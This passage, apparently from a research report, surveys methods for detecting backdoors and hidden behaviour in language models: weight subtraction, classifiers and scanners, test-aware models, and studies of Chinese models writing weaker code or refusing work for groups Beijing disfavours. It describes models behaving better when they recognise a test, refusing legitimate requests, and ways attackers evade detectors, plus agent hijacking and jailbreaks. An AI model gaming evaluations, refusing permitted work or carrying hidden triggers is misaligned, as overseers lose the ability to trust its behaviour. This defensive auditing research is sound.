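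How researchers build a test model can largely determine whether an audit succeeds. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted biases in medical decisions. An AI auditor with black-box access did much better on models that more readily stated their bias (correlation 0.79). A high success rate may therefore reflect either a good auditor or a test model that readily states its bias. For gender bias, a white-box tool also revealed less about models that had kept more of their original chat quality, which a careful attacker would presumably want to keep too.

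The developers of these methods reply that they need models with a known answer. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary commercial model, nobody can say whether the auditor missed something. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, since nobody knows which of these models most resembles a real case. TrojAI is less open to the charge that researchers design tests their own tools can pass, because people other than the competitors built its models and kept them secret. But the builders and the competitors shared a general idea of what a backdoor looks like.

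A second reply is that evading a detector can damage the model. Shen and colleagues badly damaged theirs when they evaded BAIT by scattering pieces of the planted sentence. But they had developed BAIT themselves and tested only two methods of evasion, this one and paraphrasing the planted answer. A vendor could spend far more effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore everything except the exact trigger, which would remove one of the weaknesses their scanner relies on. The published detection rates are therefore reasonable estimates for careless attackers, or for outsiders using a known method, but probably too high for a model's maker who has read the same papers.

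### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. If the prompts look artificial, it may behave better than it would in real use. The sleeper agents that reacted to the year imitated this crudely, since the researchers supplied the signal. Recent models can often detect such signals without anyone planting them, and OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

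Some developers respond by suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it classified the situation as a test. They then altered its internal activity while it ran, and it behaved under test much more as it did in normal use. They had computed the alteration from the model as it was before this training, so the alteration did not depend on knowing which behaviour they had planted.

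Sceptics can object that this was another test model with a behaviour the researchers had planted. Altering internal activity can also produce misleading results. In AuditBench, the alteration meant to make models more honest often produced false admissions of fault, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. If a model misbehaves only after such an alteration, the auditor still has to find out whether it would ever do so in normal use.

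Testers can also make the test more realistic. A law firm, for example, can give the model real documents from closed cases, with the system prompt and tools its staff use. This gives the model fewer clues than a public benchmark that it is being tested. It still won't reveal a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, such as a company's name in a file path, because that kind of backdoor doesn't depend on the model recognising a test.

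A model's ability to recognise a test is probably less of a problem for BAIT and Microsoft's scanner than for an auditor who asks questions, because neither method relies on the model to describe itself honestly. BAIT reads the probabilities after a forced first word, and the scanner collects the text a model writes when the prompt contains only formatting. But nobody has tested either method on a model trained to recognise these procedures, and the scanner's prompt would be easy to learn to recognise.

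## Experiments that searched by reading or comparing the weights

Several researchers have looked for backdoors in the weights themselves, because a model can't detect a test that doesn't involve running it. Nearly all of them compare the suspect model with a reference model, usually the one it was fine-tuned from.

### Subtracting one model from another

A customer who has both files can compare their hashes, but that shows only whether the files differ. Subtracting the weights shows what changed:

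ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

Here W is one of the model's many matrices, which are tables of weights. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a matrix turns one such list into another.

Suppose a tiny loan model represents each token by three numbers, and fine-tuning has changed one matrix by a ΔW with the rows (0, 2, −2), (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Every row is a multiple of v = (0, 1, −1), and every column is a multiple of u = (2, −1, −1). Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, and it does only one thing. It measures how well a token matches v, with the same multiplying and adding as in a probe, and then passes on that many copies of u. An auditor can compare v and u with every token in the vocabulary:

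| Token | Its numbers | Match with v: what the change responds to | Match with u: what the change promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| heron | (0, 2, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| approve | (2, 0, −1) | 1 | 5 |

Fine-tuning has changed this matrix so that "heron" pushes the model towards "approve". The auditor found both words without running the model or guessing the trigger. Researchers call this step projecting the change onto the vocabulary.

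In a real model the matrices have hundreds or thousands of rows, and fine-tuning changes them in many ways at once. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into rank-one pieces ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

where σ is the strength of each piece. The auditor projects the strongest few. LoRA add-ons suit this method because they consist of only a few such pieces for each matrix, often 8 or 16.

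### Classifiers that need labelled examples

An older approach uses a classifier instead of trying to read the change. Researchers collect many models, label each as clean or backdoored, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights. In 2024 Huster and colleagues used linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the results. Bulut reports that these worked well on several benchmarks after the researchers subtracted a reference model's weights.

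Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, applied the idea to LoRA add-ons, whose files already contain the difference from the base model. Their classifier used 20 statistics from each add-on and made no mistakes on unseen add-ons for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that even simpler measures, based on the size of the change, separated all the backdoored add-ons from the clean ones on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

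These perfect scores depend on having suitable training examples. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for each base model. Researchers can make such a collection, but nobody has a collection of backdoors planted by real vendors, and a classifier may miss a kind of backdoor that its examples didn't include. The classifier also returns only a label, so a customer can't check how it was reached.

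Model size is another problem. According to Khilar, only one detector of this kind has been measured across model sizes, and its AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. TrojAI's weight-based detectors also did worse on larger models.

### Naming a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar's own method, from November 2026, needs no poisoned examples and is meant to identify the trigger. In the experiments, a small model answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who suggest a wrong answer. If the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored version agrees with the wrong answer instead.

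For each token k in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the change acts on it:

σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW x_k‖

The vector x_k represents the token as it arrives at a given layer, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and the average covers the matrices that take x_k as input. Khilar gets x_k by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never runs.

Ranking tokens by σ alone hardly works, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned versions and asks how unusual the suspect is:

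z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152.

After settling on this formula, Khilar invented new triggers to test it. The method identified a correct token in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium with 355 million. However, the 14 models contained only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models with each phrase.

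Finding one correct token can be enough to protect a model. In a related test on six backdoors, deleting the token from every prompt cut their average success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing the model's accuracy. Another round of fine-tuning on clean data, which many customers would try first, left the success rate of similar backdoors at 99%.

Khilar also reports several negative results. The same score can flag a model as backdoored without naming the trigger, but at first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been through gentler training than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed these false alarms, at least in this small sample. With another correction, meant to stop noisy layers from obscuring informative ones, the method named the trigger for only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight.

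The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In one model whose backdoor no longer worked, the method still identified the trigger. An auditor therefore has to run the model to confirm the result. Khilar tested the full method only on models with at most half a billion weights.

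### A language model as the reader

In blog posts before the November 2026 paper, Bulut described giving a leading language model the weights of small fine-tuned models and letting it write its own analysis code. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when shown one beside a clean model. When it had to judge one model at a time, as a customer does, it flagged only 2 of 17.

For the paper, Bulut wrote a script that summarizes the differences between two models on one page. The models were the 270-million-weight versions of Google's Gemma 3 from Bulut's output comparison, adapted to write code for web requests. All the addresses in the example tasks ended in ".test", and the main backdoor changed this ending to ".invalid". For one part of the page, the script passes the numbers for "test" through part of the last layer of both models, subtracts the results and projects the difference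 onto the vocabulary. On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row shows that fine-tuning has made "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tuned versions has this change.

GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the example tasks and a few sentences on what the customer had ordered. It had to decide whether the new model did anything else that mattered for security.

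| What fine-tuning had planted | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Requests go to ".invalid", the case for which Bulut designed the page | 40 of 47 |
| Requests go to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Requests go to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| The code makes an extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Two harmful changes suggested by a different language model | 2 of 16 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |
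| The ".invalid" backdoor in a LoRA add-on | 0 of 48 |
| Nothing | 7 of 320 |

The false positive rate in the last row is 2.2%. At that rate, a company that checked one update a week would get about one false alarm a year. The 2.2% figure is one of the better estimates for any backdoor detector, because few studies test hundreds of clean models.

In all 40 detections of the main backdoor, GPT-6 Astra also described the change correctly. It flagged none of the same 47 models after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, so it was relying on that evidence. When the customer's instructions said to send requests to ".invalid", it flagged only one. A classifier trained on weights alone can't distinguish a change the customer ordered from a secret one, because the two may look the same in the weights.

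The language model may add less than these figures suggest. A short script that looked for a new word in the address part of the page also flagged 40 of the 47, though it raised 26 false alarms, compared with seven for GPT-6 Astra. The difference in their overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Most of the method's success comes from the page itself, which the table shows works mainly on one kind of backdoor. The method failed on LoRA add-ons partly because these left the last layer's main component unchanged, so half the page was empty. In a small repeat on a Gemma model with a billion weights, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

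### Decoding a change in the middle of the network

Projecting a change onto the vocabulary works best near a model's final layers. Earlier layers may represent "whale" with numbers quite unlike those that produce the word in the model's output, because later layers still transform them. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ways to correct for this on their backdoored 4-billion-weight Qwen models.

If u is the list of numbers that a change adds at some layer, the simplest projection scores the vocabulary by multiplying u by the model's output matrix W_U. (The full calculation also includes a rescaling step.) An interpretability method called the J-lens first multiplies u by another matrix J:

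token scores = W_U J u

J is an estimate of what the remaining layers do, on average, to a small change at that point. Researchers calculate it once for each base model from ordinary text. A refined version, the J++-lens, removes some of the noise from J.

One of the planted backdoors made the model work facts about whales into its answers. With the simple projection, the highest whale-related word ranked 28th among about 72,500 words and word fragments. With the J-lens it fell to 43rd, because that lens also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. With the J++-lens it ranked first. Across 12 backdoored models, the J++-lens put a word describing the hidden behaviour among the top ten in 11. These included the retrained models on which the comparison of outputs had failed.

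These ranks are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contained "the", "for" and "who". Such lists can also mislead, as the control models show. One LoRA backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and a word connected with refusals came first in its list. In the control, which always refused, such a word came second. The comparison showed that training had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

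The team also searched for triggers by projecting the lists v that the weight change responds to. The trigger ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. It ranked nearly as high in the controls, because a model learns to detect an unusual word that appears often in training, whether or not the word triggers a behavior.

Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoors with these weight-reading methods in mind. The methods failed to find them, and the backdoors still worked. Bulut did not test backdoors of this kind.

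### Three models with 671 billion weights

The largest models in the three November papers had 4 billion weights. The evidence for much larger models comes from a public contest. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find the backdoors it had planted in three models. The models turned out to be versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* describes how a contestant spent most of a month testing prompts and examining internal activity without solving any of the three models. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the public DeepSeek-V3 weights from each model's weights and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. In the first model, three neighbouring early layers responded to tokens made up of the letter O and full stops. The contestant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which helped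 work out the pattern. When the contestant typed in a small grid of Os and full stops, the model calculated the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The second model only produced a comment that the grid looked like a pattern.

Jane Street later confirmed this trigger, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three people found the first model's full trigger and behaviour, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two models.

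Another team made the same subtraction and reached a different conclusion, reported in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The strongest words for the first model concerned clean energy and the climate, those for the second concerned mathematics, and those for the third concerned denial and rejection. Each theme seemed coherent, but the energy theme had nothing to do with the Game of Life. Many of the energy words came from late layers, while the useful clue had been in early ones. With 61 layers to search and several matrices in each, an auditor can find a plausible theme that has no connection to the backdoor.

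Weight comparison has worked at this size on only one of the three models, and the contestant still had to run that model to confirm the guess. Like AuditBench, the contest included no clean models, so it gives no false positive rate. No controlled study has measured detection and false alarms on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

### The need for a reference model

When a third party has modified a known model, the original is a suitable reference. Anyone with both sets of weights could compare Harvey's Tenet with Kimi K3, or a stranger's version of Qwen with Alibaba's original. For BadSeek, projecting the difference in weights might suggest what the altered first layer does.

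When a vendor ships a new version of a model, a customer who already has the old version can also use it as a reference. The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update to Claude fits this case, although customers of closed models often have no right to inspect the weights. The vendor must also have built the new version from the old one's weights. If the vendor trained it from scratch, a weight in a given position no longer has the same function in both versions, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones reveals almost nothing.

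Even a true descendant's weights may be hard to interpret. In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples belonged to the backdoor. A real update might contain a few poisoned examples among millions of legitimate ones, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the legitimate changes could then hide the backdoor's trace. In Bulut's experiments, detection was less reliable when a smaller share of the training examples was poisoned. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 models when the share was 22% and 11 of 16 when it was 4%.

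Khilar's and Bulut's methods also need clean fine-tuned versions of the base model to show what normal training does. Khilar used at least six and Bulut several dozen. Making them takes little computing power for a model with 300 million weights, but few customers could afford it for one with 671 billion.

Some evidence suggests that an auditor can manage with less. In the study of false alarms that Bulut cites, the two auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also judged altered versions of models with 8 to 31 billion weights. They flagged 73% and 56%, respectively, of the versions with backdoors. But they could also run the models, and each backdoor consisted of a few edited neurons in the last layer, a much more concentrated change than ordinary training makes.

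If the original maker planted a function in its first release, the customer has no clean version to subtract. An earlier release from the same maker may contain the same function, and so may the unfinished version that some makers publish before they train a model for conversation. Subtraction removes whatever the two files share. In the Jane Street contest, subtracting the public DeepSeek-V3 weights helped expose what Jane Street had added, but it would have hidden anything DeepSeek itself had put there.

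## Measurements of hidden or uneven behaviour in released models

A customer who suspects a model's original maker of hiding behaviour in it usually has no clean version to compare it with. Researchers have instead given a released model the same task many times, changing only a phrase about who the work is for, and measured whether the answers get worse. Since 2025, three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for some customers whom Beijing might regard as opponents.

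### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known of these tests. The American security firm ran the full R1 model, with 671 billion weights, without using DeepSeek's app or hosted service, so that no outside filter could affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model it was a code-generating assistant, and most versions added a customer irrelevant to the task, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each task was repeated five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

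Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike compared the model's grades with a person's on 85 answers and found the model 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Some grading errors are harmless if they affect every version of the prompt equally. But code written for a Tibetan bank may mention Tibet, which could affect the grading model too.

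R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure. The absolute rise is about eight percentage points, and nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan customer still had no severe flaw.

CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. It gives no error bars and doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. If we treat the 250 answers to each version of the prompt as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Tibet increase runs from about 1 to 16 points. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but with 120 versions to compare against the baseline, about six would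 pass the usual 5% test by chance alone.

Figures from the same research had appeared in the Washington Post two months earlier. According to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes the article, 22.8% of answers had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system and did not mention Tibet. If this figure and the Tibet figure come from the same run, naming Tibet added 4.4 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The largest effect, which had little to do with Beijing's politics, came when the control system was for the Islamic State, with 42.1% of answers unsafe.

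R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, R1's visible reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They are much stronger evidence of a built-in policy than the code results, because the effect is large and the reasoning sometimes mentions policies.

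In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, in a prompt containing several of the sensitive terms. R1 built a working site with an administration page that anyone could open without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but CrowdStrike judged them far less severe.

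### Attempts to find the effect again

Researchers in an AI safety training programme tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* (gersonkroiz) describes four approaches. The first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its sensitive phrases and a control, running 20 tasks five times each. The second replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The third tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general. The fourth used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark and a conventional program that scans code for flaws. None showed a noticeable difference.

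This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers for each phrase, a test would miss a true rise from 19% to 27% about seven times in ten, and with 282 answers it would still miss it about a third of the time. The graders in one experiment also marked 85% of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for the rate to rise. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. Baselines of 19% and 85% for the same model show that the measured rate depends heavily on the tasks and the grader.

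In *SecDrift*, a larger study of a related question, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) ran 5,355 evaluations on seven models, including DeepSeek R1, a Qwen3 model and two of Meta's Llama models. They set nine coding tasks and varied the customer's industry. Two scanning programs flagged 14.0% of the code from neutral prompts and 11.4% of the code from prompts that named an industry, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The rate was 12.0% for defence and 11.5% for government. None of the eight industries differed significantly from the neutral prompts, even before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

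Two of the nine tasks accounted for all of the apparent improvement. Without them, the rates were 2.2% for neutral prompts and 2.5% for industry prompts. The researchers also tried online shops and online education as a placebo, and the rate was 10.5%. If they had tested fewer tasks or skipped the placebo, they might have reported that critical industries receive safer code.

The study doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding, because its prompts named no country and no group that Beijing opposes. For a single industry, it could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, slightly larger than CrowdStrike's Tibet effect. R1 returned code for 43% of the study's prompts. The scanners also missed many flaws. When the researchers read 90 programs from the six tasks with no flagged code, they found that 24 were vulnerable. The result does make it less likely that the word "defence",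 without a country, leads models to write worse code.

### Two studies of Qwen3-Coder

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compared code the models wrote for an unnamed user with code they wrote for a US government agency. The vulnerability score of the agency code was 130% higher for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% higher for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% higher for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was the same for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 18% lower for Claude.

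Of the 3,389 runs listed in the technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities after refusals and other exclusions. An even split across five models and 27 descriptions of the user would give seven or eight answers per combination, spread over several tasks. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times but gives no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much of the 130% is noise.

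Its test of refusals had a better control, because the researchers wrote requests in pairs, such as a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group and a similar tool for a Russian one. If a model refuses only the China version, a general avoidance of military or police work can't explain the refusal. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in every case. But the accompanying chart shows average refusal rates of 80% or less, so the pattern can't have been that uniform.

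Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural because a government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant that they worked for, say, the FBI. Lennart Heim, a researcher who found the study credible, pointed out that an agent may still learn the employer from existing code, because a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it. But Heim thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice".

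Hirundo ran the more carefully controlled test of Qwen3-Coder in October 2026. The company sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, which it calls "Westernization" when the behaviour is alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, so it has a commercial interest in finding the problem and in showing that its product fixes it.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hirundo ran its own copy of a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret, and changed only the customer in the system prompt. The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. Hirundo then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits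 from BaxBench, an academic benchmark, and a successful break-in is better evidence of a flaw than a language model's opinion of the code.

Apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese contractor. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read every other user's secrets. Hirundo also tested prompts with an added instruction to write secure code, using 70 apps per prompt. In that test, apps for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral customer.

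These percentages are relative, so the strength of the evidence depends on the underlying rates. If 30% of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, about 36% of the US contractor's would be, and with 190 apps each, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. If the rates were 60% and 71%, it would happen only about one time in 50. Comparing the two contractors also can't show whether the US contractor's code was worse than usual or the Chinese contractor's was better.

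Hirundo tested four kinds of customer and used two measures of failure, so it could make twelve pairwise comparisons even before adding the security instruction. Its three headline figures don't all use the same measure or the same pair of customers. The main results also come from a single app. *SecDrift* found that one or two tasks can create an apparent pattern, and more copies of the same app don't remove that problem. Yet Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, described the model as "systematically" writing more vulnerable code for a US organisation.

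Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its political alignment and repeated the test. All three gaps disappeared, and on ten other coding tasks the altered model built working apps as often as the original. This is the most informative part of the study because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. It lacks one important control, a model retrained by the same amount on an unrelated subject. Without it, we can't rule out that almost any retraining would have made the model less sensitive to the customer's name.

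Luria also claims that Hirundo was the first to prove that the weakness is in the weights. CrowdStrike had already tested R1's weights without an outside filter, so on this point Hirundo mainly adds a second model. Booz Allen's earlier finding that Qwen3-Coder changed most for US government users is the closest thing to a replication of Hirundo's result. But a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that its team had used the Chinese models online, where a host's filters or instructions could also have affected the answers. Alibaba's original model and Hirundo's altered version are both on Hugging Face, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the comparison.

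### Possible causes of the uneven code

Any single figure in these studies, including CrowdStrike's 27.2%, could plausibly be due to chance. Chance explains the overall pattern less well, because random errors should have affected the retailers and carmakers on CrowdStrike's list as often as Tibet and Falun Gong. Two other companies then reported a gap in a different model. The three studies agree only loosely, however, because those two companies mostly looked at American customers, while CrowdStrike's main finding concerned groups that Beijing represses.

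The difference could also come from patterns in the training data. The Washington Post's experts suggested that less experienced programmers might have written the code from Tibet or Xinjiang, and that a model might imitate it when a prompt mentions those places. If so, Western models trained on similar public code should show the same weakness. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models, but not their rates when the prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs. This explanation is less plausible for American defence contractors, since much good public code comes from the United States.

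CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the behaviour is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, so that it behaves badly when they come up, even in a programming task. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

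Two findings support this account. Makers everywhere train models not to help terrorists, which would explain the result for the Islamic State, and Hirundo's gaps disappeared after it removed the political alignment. But Kimi K2.5 also refused politically sensitive requests in Booz Allen's test, and its code got no worse for the US government, so political training alone is not enough to produce the effect. A US defence contractor also isn't a censored subject, so the account needs a further assumption, perhaps that the model has learned to treat the American military as hostile.

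The last possibility is that somebody planted the behaviour, but none of the studies found direct evidence of this. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen saw no models inserting backdoors and has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Heim called deliberate planting with these triggers "pretty implausible". Luria still describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors".

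The effect is much weaker than in experiments that planted coding backdoors, where the hidden behaviour often appeared in nearly every triggered answer. A careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is harder to notice and easier to deny, but could not count on any particular program being vulnerable. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. R1's ordinary answers would rarely reveal a narrow trigger, so this finding fits a broad association somewhat better than a planted one.

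More prompts of the same kind won't distinguish these causes. The table lists tests that could.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Choose a few phrases in advance and try them on many new tasks | The gap disappears |
| Patterns in the data | Give the same prompts to Western models, and to the Chinese model as it was before political training | These models show the gap too |
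| Side effect of political training | Give a clean model similar political training but no insecure code; compare Hirundo's method with unrelated retraining | The gap appears after political training, and only removing that training closes it |
| Planted function | Examine training records and data; check whether one exploitable flaw keeps recurring | Records show examples that pair the trigger with flawed code |

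The first test is practical to run. A researcher needs about 400 answers per phrase for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, or about 1,000 when correcting for 120 comparisons. The answers should come from many tasks, because repeats of one task tend to share the same flaws.

Only the makers have the training records. DeepSeek had not replied to the Washington Post when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. None of the four Chinese companies in Booz Allen's study responded to Fox News. Their silence isn't evidence for any of the explanations, since a company might ignore such questions whether or not it had something to hide.

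American models have had less of this scrutiny. Booz Allen's prompts included a Chinese government agency as a customer, but its published charts don't show whether Claude wrote worse code for that agency. A fair test of uneven behaviour would have American models write ordinary software for customers the US government regards as opponents.

### CAISI's evaluations

The US government has tested Chinese models too, but mostly for other weaknesses. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task.

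CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, website or other data that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them and, for example, send out the user's files. It also tested jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's safeguards. NIST (2025) reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

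None of these three results involves a secret function. In a hijacking test, the attacker is an outsider, and the model follows anybody's instructions too readily. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Political narratives appear in answers that anyone can read. A model that is easy to hijack is dangerous to use as an agent even if its maker is honest, and tests of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with altered chat templates showed that the weakness is not limited to Chinese models. Some readers have nevertheless treated such findings as signs of spying or backdoors. The Washington think tank FDD (2025), for instance, mentioned the government's investigation of DeepSeek while warning of "cyber espionage" through China's open-source models.

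CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows that test results can depend heavily on the language used. CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the average share of Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship. These scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. The published results for Kimi cover ability and censorship but include no figure for hijacking.

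By July 2026 one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had done much better against hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that no attack hijacked the model in a simulated office, where it worked as an agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious goals, and used a separate set of examples to choose the most effective attack for each situation.

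CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 took longer to break than the other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence for a ranking because it covered only one malicious goal and one way of delivering the attack, with five runs. CAISI also tested the American models with the extra filters their makers provide to the public, but tested the open-weight models without added filters, as a customer who downloads them might run them. The comparison is useful to a buyer choosing between the products, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights themselves.

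CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a version quantised to eight bits, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. To check the set-up, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results. It did not test Z.ai's hosted service, and it warns that tests there might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

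The benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report cover hacking skill, software engineering, science, mathematics, hijacking, and refusals of dangerous requests about hacking and biology. None of them measures political censorship or tests for a planted trigger, so a model with a backdoor could get the same scores as a clean one.

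## How independent assessments are organised and what a clean result is worth

CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights. An assessor of a closed model has only the access the maker grants, which may be just a chat window. The meaning of a clean result depends largely on that access.

### Four levels of access

An assessor who sees only a model's outputs can rule out misbehaviour that is common under the test conditions, but not misbehaviour that depends on a rare trigger, however much they spend. They can also check whether a host serves the model it advertises, sometimes for less than a dollar. The maker discloses very little under this kind of access, and it sees every test prompt when the tests run on its own service.

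A host can also give an assessor different answers from those it gives other customers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, tells American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect that somebody is copying their models. One of its warning signs is a new account that immediately uses as much of the service as it can. This could describe an assessor running thousands of automated tests, or an honest customer with a lot of work. A company that followed the advice without telling its customers would be adding undisclosed behaviour to its service.

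An assessor with the weights can run tests that the maker can't see or influence. They can enter future dates, quantise the model as a customer would, and use scanners that need the weight file. If they also have a trusted earlier version, they can subtract its weights from the current ones. These tests can rule out many backdoors planted by an outsider or by somebody who took no special care to hide them, but not a backdoor that the maker built with these methods in mind.

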